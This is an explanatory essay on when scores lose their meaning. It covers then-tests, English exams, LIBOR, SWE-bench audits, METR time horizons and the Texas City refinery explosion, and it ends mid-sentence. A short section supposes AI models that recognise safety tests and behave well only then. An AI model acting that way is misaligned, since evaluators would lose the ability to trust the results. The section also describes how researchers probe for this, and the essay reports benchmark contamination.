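### Asking people to look back

Medical researchers have closely studied how people's personal standards change, because patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. They call this change response shift. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) describes it as part of how patients adapt to illness and distinguishes three forms.

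Recalibration changes what the numbers on a scale mean to someone. In an example from Vanier and colleagues, a patient rates back pain at 5 out of 10, then goes through the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Reprioritisation changes how much different parts of life matter to someone. After a car crash that leaves a lasting disability, good relationships may count for more in a person's quality of life and physical abilities for less. Reconceptualisation changes what someone thinks the question covers, as when a person who has had depression begins to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

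The usual check for a changed scale is the "then-test". After a treatment or a course, people rate how they are now and how they were before. Since they give both ratings at the same time, they presumably use the same standard. The method predates the medical research, and Vanier and colleagues trace it to work in education by Howard and others in 1979. People who had taken part in a programme to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's group suspected that the participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

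*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* uses an invented conversation to show how much the method can matter. Six months after a prostate operation, a patient rates his health 5 out of 10. Looking back, he rates his health six months ago as 9, but the doctor's file shows that he rated it 3 at the time. The ordinary comparison, between the 5 and the 3, shows an improvement of 2 points. The then-test compares the 5 with the 9 and shows a decline of 4. The difference between the 9 and the 3 would count as a response shift of 6 points.

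Then the doctor reads out the old notes, and the patient remembers how anxious he had been. So at least some of those 6 points may come from bad memory, which is the main objection to the then-test. *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* separates random errors of recall, which should average out over many patients, from errors that mostly go in one direction, which a larger sample won't remove. Vanier and colleagues add that people may work out their past from what they expect to have happened. Someone who assumes that a course must have helped will tend to remember having been worse before it, so the then-test will overstate the benefit.

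A control group that didn't take the course helps account for ordinary forgetting, because its members forget too, but it doesn't help much with expectations, since those members have no reason to think they improved.

Researchers also disagree about whether response shift is an error. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes it both as a threat to comparisons over time and as useful information about how patients adapt. Whether it is an error depends on what the hospital wants to measure. A hospital that wants to know whether patients can climb stairs would be misled by patients who have stopped minding that they can't. But their changed answers may well be right if the hospital wants to know how patients judge their own lives.

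The support desk can avoid the memory problem by playing the same recorded call to a new sample of customers each year. If the call's average rating rises from 60 to 68, customers like those in the sample have become about 8 points more generous towards it. The check is imperfect because listening to a stranger's call is different from waiting for help with one's own problem.

### When the target changes: English tests

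Universities use tests such as TOEFL and IELTS to judge whether applicants know enough English to study. Applicants take these tests without help, but many students now use AI tools to read, translate, summarise and revise. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) argues that this makes a good mark weaker evidence that someone is ready for university work, and calls the problem "AI-mediated construct drift".

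Gui's argument still leaves a use for the tests, because a student needs enough English to notice when a summary is wrong or a revision has changed the meaning. The test may measure unaided English as well as it ever did, but unaided English is now a less certain guide to how well a student will cope with a course where much of the reading and writing involves AI.

The checks described so far could easily miss this. The questions may work as they always have, the markers may still agree, and the marks may even correlate as well as before with another English exam, because that exam also measures what people can do without help. An audit is useful here only if it is based on what the target requires now.

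Gui would first find out what students do, using interviews, logs, assignments and universities' AI policies. Researchers could then give the same learners similar tasks with no AI, with a restricted assistant and with wider access. If the students who do best alone are often not the ones who do best with AI, the unaided mark is a poor guide to AI-assisted work. If the ranking hardly changes, the unaided mark may still be good enough for admissions, even though the work has changed.

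Gui acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis, and the paper has no new data. Following students' later grades may not settle it either. Gui cites research showing that the link between English scores and grades already varied with the test and the subject. If the correlation fell from 0.3 to 0.2, a study would need about 700 students in each period for the difference to reach a z of 2. AI help may also be changing the grades. Gui would prefer a narrower outcome, such as a source-based writing assignment, where the researchers know what AI use the course allowed.

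The new skill may also be only partly a matter of English. Every student needs to check an AI tool's claims against the sources, but native speakers usually don't have to take these tests. If examiners added this skill to the English test, international students would have to prove something their native-speaking classmates don't. So a university could reasonably accept Gui's account of how academic work has changed and still want a test of unaided English, as long as it doesn't treat the mark as proof of anything more.

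### When AI models recognise the test

In a typical safety test, a developer puts an AI model in a made-up situation, such as an office where it could break a rule to finish a task, and counts how often it misbehaves. By late 2026, developers had reported in several system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) that their models increasingly showed signs of recognising such tests. A good result is weaker evidence of safety if the model might behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

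Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests, its measured rate is 10%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model is just as likely to misbehave in real use. The drop is gaming if training on similar tests taught the model to behave well only when it recognises one, and decay if newer models are just better at noticing artificial details.

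A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Researchers can check by running the same situation with more and fewer clues that it is artificial. If misbehaviour becomes more common as the clues are removed, the earlier results made the model look safer than it is. If nothing changes, that is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers may have removed the wrong clues.

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so setting aside the runs in which it mentions one isn't enough. Bad results can also be ambiguous, because a model might play along with a situation it thinks is fictional. The best comparison is between the test results and a sample of the model's ordinary work. But serious misbehaviour may be rare in that work. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will probably find nothing.

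## Repairing, replacing or retiring a score whose meaning has changed

Once a check shows that a score has lost its old meaning, the manager can recalibrate the instrument, replace it or retire the score. The choice depends mainly on whether the instrument still responds to what it is meant to measure, and on how much anyone needs to compare new scores with old ones.

### What each choice does to comparisons over time

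Suppose customers now give a recorded support call 68 instead of the 60 it used to get. The manager plays them a bad call and a good one too, and finds that the bad call has gone from 40 to 52 and the good one from 80 to 84. All three calls fit the line

new rating = 20 + 0.8 × old rating

so a 76 today is worth (76 − 20)/0.8, or 70 on the old scale. With this recalibration, the survey can carry on and the manager can still compare this year with five years ago.

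Recalibration works only while the instrument still responds to quality. If the three calls now scored 92, 94 and 96, the slope would be 0.1, and converting back would multiply every random error by 10. A monthly average that is typically off by 2.5 points would typically be off by 25 after conversion.

At that point the manager needs a new instrument. Linking means running the old and new instruments together to learn how to convert scores from one to the other. Suppose the company sends both surveys to the same callers for three months. The agents' old ratings have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The new survey asks how fully the agent fixed the problem, from 0 to 10, and the agents' results have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The simplest conversion matches scores that are equally far from the average:

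new = 7 + (0.8/10) × (old − 60)

An old rating of 70 becomes a new rating of 7.8. This conversion is fairly safe for the desk's average but less so for individual agents. A charming agent who rarely fixes anything might have an old rating of 70 and a new one of 6, and would seem to drop from 7.8 to 6 in the month of the switch.

Linking also carries over any distortion in the old score during the overlap. If vouchers had already pushed the old average from 60 to 80, the conversion would treat 80 as equal to 7. An accurate 60 from before the vouchers would then convert to 5.4, and the desk would seem to have improved a lot when it hadn't. So the overlap should happen before the old score fails, or the manager should use an audit to correct the old score first.

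| Choice | When it works | Comparison with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The instrument still responds to the target, and someone can measure how the scale has moved | Continues on the old scale |
| Replace and link | The old instrument still works well enough to compare with the new one | Continues, with the conversion's errors added |
| Replace without linking | The old instrument is too damaged to convert | Starts again |
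| Retire | No available instrument is good enough, or nobody needs the number | Ends |

### LIBOR and the missing loans

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Lenders used it to set the interest on company loans, mortgages and derivatives, and by the mid-2010s about $200 trillion of contracts depended on the dollar version alone. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated what they would pay for loans of various lengths. The administrator dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest.

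This made sense while banks made plenty of such loans. After the financial crisis of 2008 they made far fewer, but LIBOR still came out every day. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that for one combination of currency and loan length, about a dozen banks had made just 15 potentially suitable transactions in all of 2016. If a dozen banks each submitted one estimate on 250 working days, they would have produced about 3,000 estimates, or about 200 for every transaction.

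LIBOR's other problem, manipulation, is much better known. Some traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's estimates to raise or lower them slightly for profit. On $100 billion of contracts, a shift of 0.01 percentage points is worth $2.5 million over three months. During the crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier than they were. Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million in 2012, and other banks paid more. Britain put LIBOR under regulation and made rigging it a crime.

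Catching the manipulators reduced G, the part of the score that doesn't reflect the target. But an honest banker with no recent loans still had to guess. The administrator tried to repair the score by telling banks to use real transactions where they had them, then related transactions, and expert judgement only as a last resort. Where the loans had disappeared, banks still had to rely on expert judgement.

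So regulators chose to replace LIBOR. For dollars, the main successor was SOFR, a rate based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. These loans totaled around a trillion dollars on a typical day in 2021. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was, because lending overnight against a government bond is safer than lending to a bank for three months with no collateral. Switching an old contract directly to SOFR would therefore have reduced the borrower's interest payments at the lender's expense.

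The derivatives industry linked LIBOR and SOFR by using the median gap between them over the five years to 5 March 2021. For three-month dollar loans, this was 0.26161 percentage points. SOFR only began in 2018, so the earlier part of the comparison relied on figures reconstructed from older transactions. A company that had been paying LIBOR plus 2% would pay SOFR plus 2.26%, or 6.26% if SOFR averaged 4% over the interest period.

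The median keeps one crisis from inflating the spread for years afterwards. If the gap in five quarters were 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.30 and 1.40 points, the median would be 0.26 but the mean would be 0.46. But a fixed spread can't widen when banks get into trouble. In late March 2020, three-month LIBOR was around 1.4% while SOFR was close to zero. The fixed spread preserved roughly what borrowers paid in normal times, but lenders who had relied on LIBOR to rise with banks' own borrowing costs lost that protection.

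Ending LIBOR was also slow because many contracts used it and few of them had a workable plan for its end. Some would have frozen the interest at the last published rate for the rest of the loan. Congress passed a law in 2022 to move many of these contracts to SOFR plus the fixed spread, and the panel banks stopped submitting dollar estimates in mid-2023. For a while afterwards, the administrator published a LIBOR calculated from SOFR, for old contracts only. The label "synthetic" was important because this rate kept the LIBOR name but no longer came from banks' estimates.

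### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Banks largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI models write software, had faulty marking and questions whose answers had leaked.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from bugs and requests that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the written description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It passes only if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking anything else. Some of the tests turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems. The 500 problems kept after this review became SWE-bench Verified. For a while, this repair worked well enough that most leading developers reported their scores on the new version.

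Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models were struggling or the test was flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they found.

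They judged that 59.4% of the 138 were so flawed that even a very capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

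The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 found them hard, and it comes to about 82 problems. If those were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the project's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. Some of the solutions may be lucky guesses, but the 31 are a good reason to suspect contamination, meaning that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data.

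To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original programmers' fix, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorised. One AI judge rated how much the model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce details of at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so the results show that contamination exists but not how much it raised the models' scores.

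Flawed tests lowered the scores and contamination raised them, but the two errors didn't cancel out and leave the scores roughly right. Suppose one model solves 400 of the 418 sound problems and none of the flawed ones, while another solves 370 sound problems and remembers the answers to 30 flawed ones. Both score 80%, although the first is better at programming. Memory helps most on problems whose tests reject correct solutions, so as models approached the ceiling, further gains depended increasingly on what they had seen in training.

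OpenAI could have repaired the flawed tests, but not the contamination, because the problems and their solutions were public and already in the training data. The contamination is decay if developers trained on public code without thinking about the benchmark, and gaming if any of them added the answers on purpose. Either way, the questions were no longer new to the models, so OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

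### When the replacement is also faulty

OpenAI had some evidence in favour of Pro. The same probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the tests also needed checking.

The day after the announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common flaw it reported was that the tests were too lenient. One problem was to add a way to register on a website without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, the original programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests passed only solutions that reproduced the mistake.

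In July, OpenAI agreed that SWE-Bench Pro was unreliable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents investigated the flagged problems, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged problem separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, on 8 July according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). In one broken problem, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the test required two.

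The two audits disagree about which faults were most common. The LessWrong post blamed leniency, whereas OpenAI's engineers chose it as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The scores suggest, though, that leniency, guessing or memory mattered quite a lot. The best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or to 587 of the 731 problems. If 249 problems were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken problems. Using the agents' lower count of 200 broken problems, at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones.

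Checking a small random sample of problems before the switch would have caught this. If 30% of problems are broken, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 21 and 39 broken ones, more than enough reason to delay a recommendation. This time OpenAI named no successor and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Saturation and a scale without a top mark

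A benchmark can also stop being useful because the leading models all do too well on it. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, is a typical case. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the best-known models' scores rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious. Once the leading models all score between 88% and 93%, the differences between them may be noise.

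Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, link many benchmarks so that researchers can follow progress after any one of them saturates. In their model, the expected score depends on the AI model's capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and how sharply the benchmark separates models, α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose α is 1. On an easy benchmark with D = 0, models with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 would score 88%, 95% and 98%. On a harder one with D = 4, they would score 12%, 27% and 50%, which shows the gaps in capability more clearly. Researchers can place the two benchmarks on one scale by using models tested on both. However, the method can't detect whether an old score was inflated, so contaminated results would distort the shared scale.

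METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, took a different approach and gave its scale no top mark. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. A simple version of the curve is

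chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the human time and h is the time horizon. With a horizon of 2 hours, a model would have a 50% chance on a 2-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour one. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model may finish a 2-hour task in minutes.

Unlike an MMLU score, a time horizon has no maximum, but a model can still complete every task used to measure it. If a suite has only five 30-hour tasks, a model with a 60-hour horizon would complete all five about 13% of the time, and one with a 600-hour horizon about 78% of the time. Five successes can't rule out either horizon, so the estimate becomes imprecise for the most capable models.

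METR first responded by extending the suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models and published the old and new results side by side, a good example of linking. Here are the results for four of those models.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
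|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor fits all four models. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times the later GPT-4's under version 1.0 and 59 times under version 1.1. Dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one gives 25, which neither version supports. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days under version 1.0 to 131 under version 1.1, and METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A reader who missed the version number could easily mistake part of that change for faster progress.

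METR had also changed its testing software. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. It found that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the changes.

The repair didn't last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 66. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Recent estimates were also more sensitive to modelling choices. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered them by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

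When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's result as "at least" 16 hours. This was a sensible way to report a score at the limit of what the test could measure, because a lower bound can be correct even when the best single estimate is mostly guesswork.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee calculates that paying one programmer $50 an hour for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. By September METR was judging Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, with a few tests of its own. It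 used a similar mix for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in both cases Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This evidence covers more than software tasks can, but it depends more on the developer, and nobody can plot it on the old chart.

In November METR published a new version of the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer tasks, along with open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's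 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons on tasks a computer can check are about a working week and double every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so METR extended the measure's range partly by accepting less certainty about how long the tasks take people.

How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR had hired better programmers for the harder tasks.

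Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

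Using a link outside the range where anyone has checked it is also risky. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines time horizons that others had extrapolated from a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. Bad extrapolation may explain part of the gap, but some of it comes from comparing two different targets, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, as METR itself warns.

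### Rules to set while the score still works

The manager should run the old and new instruments on the same cases for an overlap period, and decide beforehand how precise the conversion between their scores must be. Suppose the gap between a customer's scores on two surveys typically varies by 20 points around the average gap. If 400 customers answer both surveys, the manager can estimate the average gap to within about 20/√400, or 1 point. The overlap should also cover varied conditions, because three quiet months would not have shown how far the interest-rate benchmarks LIBOR and SOFR could separate in a crisis. If the software, the questions and the graders all have to change, the manager should change them one at a time or test one change separately, as METR did.

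Every published score should be labeled with the version of the instrument that produced it, and charts should mark where the version changes. Where possible, the publisher should rerun old cases on the new version instead of converting their scores, which requires keeping the old cases. METR couldn't rerun some early models because their developers had withdrawn them.

**Review dates.** How often to review a score depends on how quickly it can fail. The lending that LIBOR measured dwindled over years, but scores on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. A yearly review could have missed almost the whole useful life of that test. A quarterly review would have suited it better, plus an extra one whenever a score jumped or stalled. The reviewer can use the checks for decay, such as repeating the audit or testing individual questions.

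The publisher should write down in advance the criteria for retiring the score. The thresholds below are only examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

| Warning sign | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence behind the score | Stop publishing if fewer than 50 real transactions support it in a month |
| Faulty questions | Suspend rankings if a random audit finds more than 10% broken |
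| Contamination | Replace the questions if models can recite answers to more than 5% |
| Saturation | Stop ranking the leaders once the gaps between them are smaller than the margin of error |
| Results beyond the instrument's range | Report only "at least" the highest reliable value |

These rules are much easier to agree on before anyone knows whom they will hurt. After that, a company's place in a ranking gives it a reason either to keep the ranking or to look for faults in it. OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. Its findings on Pro are still credible, partly because an outside critic had found serious faults first, but a rule agreed the year before would have given people less reason to be suspicious.

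The rules should also cover what happens to anything that depends on the score. LIBOR's older contracts left this out, which proved expensive. A support desk that bases bonuses on a survey could agree that, if the survey ends, it will pay last year's average bonus until the new survey has run for six months.

A score can be retired for one use and kept for others. A test on which every leading model scores 95% is useless for ranking them, but a developer can still use it to compare small, cheap models or to check whether an update has broken something.

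## Searching for failures a score cannot register

A score can be accurate for everything it covers and still give no warning of a disaster. In March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's injury rate had been improving, which BP's managers took as a sign that the whole site was getting safer.

### The injury rate at Texas City

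The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that operators restarting part of the refinery after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. Liquid shot out of a stack open to the air and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed about 120 feet from the stack.

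In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that that year's safety performance might also be the best ever. Meanwhile, releases of oil, gas or chemicals from the equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three people had died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. BP's executives considered stepping in further but didn't, because the injury rate had improved.

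The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, explains the mistake. An injury rate mostly counts routine accidents such as falls. Preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks is a different job, known as process safety, and major accidents are too rare to affect the injury rate in a normal year. Suppose a refinery has about 20 injuries a year, and neglected maintenance doubles the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. The injury count would show no sign of the change in 98 years out of 100, and in the other two it would rise only after an explosion.

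The injury rate may have been fairly accurate about what it covered. The Baker Panel accepted that BP had made workers much safer from everyday accidents. Some of the improvement may have been gaming, since the refinery's plan for 2005 warned that fear of the consequences kept staff from reporting every incident. But even if staff had reported every injury, the rate would not have shown the danger.

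Pressure on the injury rate probably made things worse. In a survey shortly before the explosion, staff told consultants that managers watched individual safety more closely because it "counted" for or against them. In 2003, the refinery had also stopped counting completed process safety tasks towards bonuses. It completed 95% of these tasks on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will shift in this way when a reward covers only part of a job.

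After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP had acknowledged that counting days off work could give "a false sense of security". The federal workplace safety agency also relied on injury figures, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. After the accident, the Baker Panel recommended a set of process safety indicators. The Chemical Safety Board made 26 recommendations of its own and has closed all but one in the two decades since.

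### Why studying the score doesn't help

In the terms used earlier, protection from everyday injuries was T1, the part of the target that the score covers, and process safety was T2, the part it leaves out. Two refineries with the same T1 and very different T2 will therefore have the same injury rates until one of them has an explosion. More injury data, a longer trend or a comparison with another injury count can't reveal the difference.

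There is one partial exception. If T1 and T2 usually rise and fall together, the score is indirect evidence about both. A company that is careless about ladders may well be careless about safety valves, and the consultants at Texas City thought that managers who put up with bad equipment encouraged workers to take risks. But the only way to find out whether the two parts go together is to measure T2 at least a few times. At Texas City, the injury rate improved while leaks became more common. (Better reporting might explain some of the extra leaks, but nobody could know that without looking into them.)

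So the search has to start with the target and work towards the score.

### Listing failures and tracing their effects

The easiest method is to list the ways the target could fail and ask what would have to happen for each one to move the score. A list for a refinery might begin like this.

| Failure | Would the injury rate move? |
|---|---|
| A worker falls off a ladder | Yes |
| A level gauge sticks | No |
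| A safety valve is two years overdue for testing | No |
| Gas leaks at night with nobody nearby | No |
| A tower overfills, but nothing escapes | No |
| A tower overfills and the vapour explodes | Yes, but only once people are hurt |

The support desk's rating can help the manager catch a failure only if the company texts the caller, the caller replies, the failure affects the reply and the manager sees the result in time to act. If any of these steps fails, there is a blind spot. The faulty phone menu prevents the first step, and an agent who confidently gives wrong advice about a warranty prevents the third, because the customer may happily give a 95 and find out about the mistake a year later.

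But people can't trace a failure they haven't thought of or have dismissed. Staff at Texas City carried out formal hazard reviews but marked overfilling the tower as not a credible scenario. As a result, they didn't treat the tower's level gauge as critical or give it priority for maintenance.

A ready-made checklist can make this worse. BP's accident investigators worked from a "Comprehensive List of Causes", and the Baker Panel found that people using such a list rarely look for anything that isn't on it. The word "comprehensive" probably added to the problem. BP also used the same list for falls and explosions, which tended to steer investigators towards workers' mistakes and away from engineering and management.

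It is better to start with the outcomes that would matter most, such as "flammable liquid gets out", and work backwards to list everything that could lead to them. The people doing the work should help write the list. At Texas City, the consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". When the people closest to the equipment are far more worried than the score would justify, someone should find out what they are worried about, even though they may be worried about the wrong things.

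### Replaying past incidents

A manager can also check how the score moved before, during and after each past failure. If a serious failure did not affect the score, the manager has found a blind spot without having to imagine it.

Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. The refinery's computers recorded this, but operators didn't report it and managers didn't review it. A manager who compared those startups with the injury rate would have seen that the rate didn't reflect them. The gauge had a blind spot too, because it couldn't measure how far above its range the liquid had risen.

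A replay can only include incidents that someone recorded. The system that released the liquid in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were missing from every BP database, and staff had recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, so a search of its safety investigations would have missed the other six. It is therefore worth searching records unrelated to the score, such as repair orders, complaints, insurance claims and automatic machine logs.

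Comparing organisations by their recorded failures is risky, because a long list of past incidents may be a sign of good records. Lin and colleagues warn that automated driving companies differ in how much data they can get from their vehicles, so one company may seem to have more failures partly because it detects more of them.

### Planting known faults

Past incidents may not include the failure that matters most, so a manager can also create a fault on purpose and see whether anything registers it. This is called fault seeding. The support desk could set one option on a test copy of its phone menu to hang up on callers, send test calls through it and check whether any of the desk's reports change. A refinery can't safely overfill a tower as a test, but its engineers can send an alarm a false signal that the level is too high and check whether it sounds.

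Seeding also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose a programmer plants 50 bugs in a copy of a program and the automatic tests catch 40 of them, or 80%. If the same tests have found 20 real bugs, and they catch real bugs as easily as planted ones, the program probably started with about 20/0.8, or 25, real bugs, and about five remain. With only 50 planted bugs, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so the original total could be from about 22 to 30.

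The bigger problem is that the planted bugs may not resemble the real ones. A programmer in a hurry will plant simple mistakes, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and tests usually catch those. Tests may be much worse at catching a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. Reusing bugs from the program's history makes the estimate more realistic. Someone other than the author of the tests should choose the bugs, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to find.

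The planted faults need a complete list and a date for removal, and nobody should plant one where it could hurt a real customer.

### Examining cases the metric passed

Finding a metric's blind spots requires investigating good scores, because a failure the score can't register will be among the cases that look fine. Most organisations investigate only bad scores.

The figures from BP's refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, showed no overdue equipment inspections from 2000 to 2004. Yet a BP audit in 2002 found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels past their inspection dates. When the Baker Panel sent its own engineers, they also found overdue inspections, and the Panel questioned whether the refinery's figures were valid.

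At another BP refinery, in Whiting, Indiana, the same engineers checked a set of rupture disks, thin metal seals that burst to let pressure escape through a relief valve. Pressure had been building up between the disks and the valves, which could have stopped the system from working in an emergency. Operators had logged the readings every quarter for two years, and seven of the eight were too high, but no one recognised what this meant until the outside engineers looked at them.

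The reviewers should look beyond what the metric measures, because reapplying its checklist will mostly confirm its results. An expert who listens to a support call that scored 95 should ask whether the customer's problem is really solved, and whether anything about the call would worry the company if it happened a thousand times. Reviewing a random sample of passing cases shows how common hidden failures are. It is also worthwhile to check extra cases where a failure would do the most harm, but the reviewers should count these separately because they aren't typical.

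Choosing reviewers involves a trade-off. Lin and colleagues point out that the company running an AI system usually has the fullest records of how it behaves, but has an interest in the result. Outsiders are more independent but may not know where to look. A mixed team is probably best, as long as the outsiders can choose which cases to examine.

### Estimating how many faults the reviewers missed

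Even good reviewers miss failures. If two of them search the same material separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many failures they both missed. The method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found 10 of A's 20, which suggests that B finds about half of the faults there are. If B's 15 are half of the total, the total is about 30. In general,

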